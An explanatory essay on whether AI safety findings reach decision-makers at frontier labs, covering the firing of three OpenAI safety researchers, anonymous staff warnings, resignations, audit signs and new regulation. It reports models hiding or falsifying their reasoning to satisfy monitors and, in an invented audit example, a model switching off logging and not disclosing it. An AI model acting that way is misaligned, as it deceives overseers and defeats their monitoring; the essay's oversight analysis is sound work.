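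Outside researchers may also have their own disputes with the company. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote publicly that OpenAI wasn't giving evaluators the access it had promised. Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. An employee who brought a sensitive concern to an outside researcher during such a dispute would have to trust the researcher to be discreet.

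Informal contact is more private, but what the employee was allowed to say is more open to dispute. That question is central to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had all worked on whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a cross-industry paper, co-authored by Wang, which argued that developers should preserve models' written reasoning because it gives a rare view of how the models make decisions. At OpenAI, Korbak helped investigate why models in Astra's class had become harder to monitor in this way.

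In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing the new designs that could leave less of this reasoning to read. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He told The Wall Street Journal that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he had given Greenblatt a copy with company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

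Korbak had raised the loss of monitoring internally for months, and had also argued for METR to get wider access to the Hugging Face investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and wanted the whole industry to slow down. She and hundreds of her colleagues signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for slower development.

On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique that supposedly made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, they found Signal chats with Greenblatt that had disappearing messages switched on. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. News of the dismissals came out on 1 October.

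OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations but gave no specific reasons. In a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had discussed publicly. They said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI doesn't dismiss anyone for doing so. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the use of Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

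The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that they never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. Each describes hearing a different reason:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
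- Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He called the firing "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she said she had asked for its removal nearly a year earlier. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she says, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

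On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of The Information's article, which they said had undermined their work on limits for such designs. They wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed throughout. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations.

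Korbak said his former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns as well as to talk to outsiders. OpenAI says fierce debates happen there every day. Korbak's evidence is what colleagues told him, and people who felt unaffected had less reason to contact him. But fear could spread whichever side is right about the dismissals, because staff who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure they won't do the same. OpenAI may have good legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details, as thezvi acknowledges, but withholding them still harms the people who work there.

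The House Democrats wrote to OpenAI to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. A lawsuit could be more effective than the letter. Balesni's conversations with the board member and the executive might count as protected reports under SB 53, if they were about a danger serious enough to meet the law's definition. Korbak's messages to Greenblatt almost certainly wouldn't. If one of the three sued and showed that a protected report had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove, not just assert, that it had independent reasons for it.

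### Why staff talked to Axios

Eight weeks after the dismissals, Mills (2026) described internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In some internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to control. The most advanced had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading versions of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

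An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a fair objection to cancelling releases as a solution, since the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release.

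Mills doesn't report why the sources went to a journalist despite having inside access. They may have done so because their complaint didn't fit the official channels, which work best for a broken rule or a specific danger. These people disagreed with their companies about whether to train and release such models at all. Both companies were also already debating this internally, so another memo would have taken the same argument to the same executives, while a news story could reach investors, regulators and Congress. Some OpenAI staff may have wanted anonymity because of the dismissals, but that explains less about the sources at Anthropic.

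Agreement among two dozen people, especially people at competing companies, is decent evidence that the worry is real and isn't confined to one team, but it doesn't show how common the worry is. Readers don't know how many of the sources worked at each company, how many had tested the models themselves, or how many had heard about the same alarming result from the same colleague. Mills also spoke to people outside the companies. The pacing petition is better evidence of numbers. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signatures from OpenAI staff, and Wang guessed that all 1,386 signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of employees at the leading developers. But a person can want the industry to slow down without believing that a particular model is too dangerous to release.

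Anonymous accounts are even weaker evidence on technical questions, such as whether a model deliberately wrote a false version of its reasoning. Answering that would require the transcripts and a way to check what the model was actually doing, and Mills published neither. The two companies did not dispute the claim in their quoted replies, but companies often decline to discuss unreleased models whether or not a story is accurate.

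The article drew the attention of lawmakers. Representative Greg Casar, who had led the letter about the dismissals, wrote that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Testifying in public would end the employees' anonymity, which is their best protection. They might not gain legal protection in return, because it is unclear whether a congressional committee counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

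### Resignation

People who resign can speak under their own names without fear of being fired, but they may still have a lot to lose. According to Transformer, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company later. Confidentiality agreements generally still apply after someone leaves, so it is safer for a former employee to call a company reckless than to describe the test result that prompted the criticism.

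Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached an unusually large audience. He told The Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had been a turning point for him, and he left days later, publicly warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman endorsed slower development soon afterwards. Coxon may have influenced them, but METR's report, the petition and the attack itself also added pressure to slow down.

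Resigning also removes a critic from the place where decisions are made. After leaving, Coxon could not read the next risk report or object to it before a launch, and a former employee's knowledge of a company's models goes out of date within a few months. Someone who plans to resign over a finding would do well to put the finding in writing first and send it to a colleague who is staying.

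## How can one tell that safety findings are not reaching the people who decide?

Written objections, hotlines and resignations depend on an employee who knows that a finding didn't reach the people who decide and is willing to take a risk over it. A board or an auditor can also check for such findings directly in records that many developers already keep. Interviews with people who did related work at technology companies, mostly before the current generation of AI models, give some idea of where to look.

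### What the interview studies found

Most of these studies cover "responsible AI", a field that includes fairness and privacy as well as safety. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). They found participants through contacts and referrals, so the group isn't a random sample. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Participants most often described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, such as disastrous press coverage.

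Several interviewees said their seniority was the reason colleagues listened to their concerns. People shared information through personal relationships, and one person circulated screenshots of a system's bad outputs among influential colleagues to win support. When information spreads this way, how far a finding travels depends on who found it. An auditor could check for this by comparing how often findings by junior and senior staff reach an executive.

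*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The lead author contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviewees may have been unusually frustrated, but the study may also have missed the people with the most to hide or lose.

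Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model. Corrections then had to be rushed before the launch, if they were feasible at all. Interviewees had better experiences when they reviewed a product at the design stage.

Few of them could order a change, so they relied on persuasion. One found out who had the most influence on a product team before he presented his results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help the team make a better product. That approach may get a problem fixed, but a product manager who takes a warning as advice about quality has little reason to pass it on to an executive.

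Reorganisations also broke up the relationships that this persuasion depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried.

Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said the company was well managed and that "issues like that rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The director may have been sincere, because an executive who receives no findings can't easily tell whether there are none or they aren't getting through.

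Both studies are old, but later research found similar problems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Documentation of this work had improved, though. Studies from 2018 to 2022 often found none, while later ones describe it as routine and sometimes as part of an employee's performance targets. Some staff fear that documentation has become a box-ticking exercise, but an auditor today should still have more records to examine than one in 2019.

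Nearly all of this evidence is what employees say about their employers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) comes closest to a direct account of managers softening a test. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who worked on or near red teams, which attack a system to find its faults. Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. On the fifth day of one test, a tester's boss hinted that they should "let the blue team win", meaning the defenders, to avoid trouble later. In another case, testers broke into weather-prediction software and paused its sensors, and furious leaders ordered them to stop.

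One participant also thought that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model became less creative, because they looked for faults where the developers had already built defences. Working closely with developers could therefore weaken testing even when pay and loyalty have no influence. But several of the 17 participants were university researchers, more than half of all participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and the study wasn't about the companies that build the most capable models.

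Researchers have interviewed staff at those companies about other subjects. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant said that "the leaders are aware of these worries and talk openly about them". That is encouraging, but leaders can discuss a general worry without hearing about a specific test result that might delay a launch. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked employees of frontier developers what happens to their findings as they pass up to leadership. The older interviews therefore suggest what to look for at OpenAI or Anthropic, but they are not evidence of what happens there.

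### Five signs and their innocent explanations

Setting a launch date before safety tests start is often harmless, because the final tests need a nearly finished model and the date may only be a plan. For each of the last several releases, an auditor can list when the company set the date, when testers first got the model, and when the company ruled out each alternative, for instance by promising a feature to customers. If launches have slipped after bad results, the early date probably did little damage. If every launch happened on the planned day and testers dropped tests to meet it, the results probably came too late to change much.

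Conclusions may also get weaker between a tester's draft and the memo for the decision-makers. Some softening is normal even when everyone is honest. Testers write up results that look bad, and some of those look bad only by chance, so repeated tests will look milder on average. Managers also catch real mistakes. The Google director who edited the reviewers' document on Bard said she had done so.

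An honest correction should come with new data or a stated reason, dated between the two versions, and the tester can say whether they agreed with it. An auditor should also check whether the company repeats tests that gave reassuring results. If it repeats only those with worrying results, its summaries will become skewed towards good news even if nobody edits them.

Another sign is a run of launch meetings with no recorded dissent. People may be keeping quiet, although it is also possible that everyone agreed or that the company settled the objections beforehand. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on a report were each present in 40 to 80 per cent of its cases. The study covers only people who spoke up anyway, and employees who never did may have been more afraid.

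An anonymous survey can help show whether testers who raised no objection to a launch agreed with it or kept quiet. It could ask testers whether they disagreed with a launch in the past year, whether they put the objection in writing, and if not, why not. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends such surveys, along with private interviews, because staff may censor themselves in front of outside reviewers too. They may worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or all stand to gain from a launch that raises the company's value. If several testers report an objection and the minutes contain none, the auditor knows which meetings to examine.

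Another warning sign is that decisions never change after a finding. Analysts may have persuaded engineers to fix the problems before the launch meeting, but then the engineers' records should contain fixes that refer to the findings. An auditor should also count smaller changes, such as an extra safeguard or a release to fewer customers.

A run of unchanged decisions is easy to misread when the run is short. Suppose a company changes one in ten of the decisions on which it receives a serious finding. The chance that 20 such decisions would all go ahead unchanged is about 12 per cent (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). That chance falls below 5 per cent only after 29 decisions, and a developer with a few major releases a year would need a long time to reach that number.

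Finally, a company may keep losing the people responsible for a particular risk. They may be leaving because nobody acts on their findings, but AI researchers also get good offers elsewhere. OpenAI's head of safety left in July 2026, but several executives with no safety role left around the same time.

If a company has five people in charge of different risks and loses three in a year, its usual staff turnover strongly affects how surprising that is. If 15 per cent of all staff leave each year, chance alone would produce a loss of three or more about 3 per cent of the time. At 30 per cent turnover, it would do so about 16 per cent of the time. Exit interviews can help explain the departures if somebody outside the reporting line conducts them. An investigator can also check what happened to each departing person's open findings. A company that cares about the risk will quickly give them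 to a named successor. Otherwise, they may sit untouched, or somebody may close them without doing any new work.

### Following one finding through the records

A tracing test is a more direct method. An internal auditor could run one, and so could an embedded evaluator who can read staff messages.

1. Choose a finding at random from the raw test results or the list of reported problems. The findings people remember are often the ones that caused an argument.
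2. Date the discovery by its first trace, such as a test log or a chat message, rather than by the date on the report.
3. Collect every later version, including drafts, slides and messages, and put them in order.
4. List who received each version, who opened it and who replied. A link in an executive's inbox doesn't show that the executive read anything.
5. Compare the first version, the last version before the decision and the minutes of the decision. For each fact that disappeared, look for new evidence that would justify leaving it out.

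The table applies this to the invented example of the model that switched off a logging tool, with the launch planned for 23 March.

| Date | Record | What it contains | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Test log | Logging switched off in 6 of 200 runs, and not mentioned in the model's report | Tester |
| 4 March | First draft | "High: disables logging and doesn't disclose it, 6 of 200 runs" | Tester, head of research |
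| 10 March | Log of the repeat test | 0 of 50 runs after new training | Tester, two engineers |
| 11 March | Second draft | "Medium: seen in an early version, fixed" | Tester, head of research, two engineers |
| 16 March | One-page summary | "Minor tool-use issue, resolved" | Executives |
| 17 March | Minutes of the launch meeting | "No open safety issues. Approved" | Executives |

The finding took 15 days to reach the launch meeting, including six days of waiting for machines. The executives heard about the problem, but they didn't hear that the model had failed to disclose what it did, how often this happened, or that the claim of a fix depended on only 50 runs. Checking only whether they had heard about the problem would not reveal these omissions.

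The first change in wording is easier to defend than the second because it followed new evidence. On 11 March the head of research had 50 clean runs, although these were too few to support more than "not seen again". Nobody produced any new evidence between 11 and 16 March, yet "medium" became "minor". The auditor should therefore ask who wrote the summary and why, rather than ask the executives why they ignored a warning.

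The summary "resolved" would be reasonable if the records were slightly different. The engineers might have discovered on 9 March that the training had rewarded speed, removed that reward and then seen 300 clean runs. If the fault still occurred in 3 per cent of runs, the chance of 300 clean runs would be only about 1 in 9,000. A busy executive wouldn't need much more than the summary in that case.

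Even an accurate memo helps only if its readers understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a method for making people's understanding explicit enough for others to assess. Its main example is a fictional robot manufacturer deciding whether to let an AI agent write its product code. A cruder method would be to ask each executive, a few days after a launch meeting, which risks they had accepted and on what evidence. The auditor could then compare the answers with the tester's first draft.

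Tracing one finding can show how it got lost, but not how often this happens. If an auditor traced 20 randomly chosen findings and 7 failed to arrive intact, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 59 per cent. The auditor could also trace some commercial problems for comparison, such as a fault that was losing customers. If those reach the chief executive in two days and safety findings take two weeks, slow paperwork doesn't fully explain the delay.

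Tracing works only on what people write down. A manager can talk a tester out of a finding without leaving a record, and staff who know that an auditor will read their drafts may write more cautiously. If lawyers review the drafts, some versions may become legally privileged, and the auditor may not be allowed to see them. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, has no right to see privileged material. The auditor should therefore interview the tester as well, ideally before reading the file.

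### What outsiders can see and check

Outsiders normally see only the final document. They can compare its date with the launch date, notice who leaves and read what the company publishes after an accident. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack disclosed more than most, because it dated three earlier warnings and acknowledged what the responsible leaders hadn't understood. But OpenAI chose whether to publish that report, and did so only after the damage had happened.

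Scores for published frameworks can't establish whether safety findings reach the people who decide. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 75 per cent for having a clear protocol for go/no-go decisions. The company could follow that protocol exactly while its Safety Advisory Group received a softened report. The governance grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index have a similar limit if reviewers base them on what companies publish or tell them. A company might improve its grade by publishing a good whistleblowing policy that its staff are afraid to use.

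The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models). An investigator could therefore identify the people responsible and ask them when they first heard of a finding. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), European Commission rules also require developers to explain in their model reports why they are going ahead with a deployment. An investigator could compare those reasons with the test results. But the company writes both the list of responsibilities and the reasons, so a regulator who only reads them is relying on the company's own account.

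Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed in July 2026. Large developers must implement and comply with their safety frameworks as well as publish them (DLA Piper, 2026). An independent third party must audit their compliance every year, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first such requirement in any US state. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) contrasts this independent verification with reliance on documents that developers write themselves. The frameworks must cover internal governance and the risks of internal use (bill summary in LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

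The auditor checks the developer's conduct, but against rules that the developer wrote. If the developer promises in its framework that an advisory group will receive the test results, the auditor can check whether the group received them. If the framework doesn't cover drafts or dissent, the company might pass even if a manager softened every memo. Specific promises also give developers more ways to fail an audit, which could encourage vaguer frameworks.

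The audit requirement also doesn't start until 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), a local news report published before the signing, had given 2027. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The largest developers could easily afford these penalties, so a bad audit may hurt them more through publicity.

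Hoodline also reported that developers must publish a redacted version of each audit report and send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. They must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. This requirement could be one of the most useful parts of the law, because someone investigating an accident in 2031 could find out what the auditor knew in 2028.

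The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, also aims to check what companies do. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work as intended, which requires more than reading a policy. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies will develop standards among themselves, and the four commitments don't require them to publish the auditors' findings.

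The board committee may be the most promising part of the accord. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it will "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" as well as from the internal and external auditors. Read literally, this lets the people who run the tests report to the board without going through the head of research. But a company could also satisfy the wording by having the head of research combine the teams' reports into one. Directors could guard against this by asking for the testers' original reports along with the summary, and by occasionally tracing a finding they choose.
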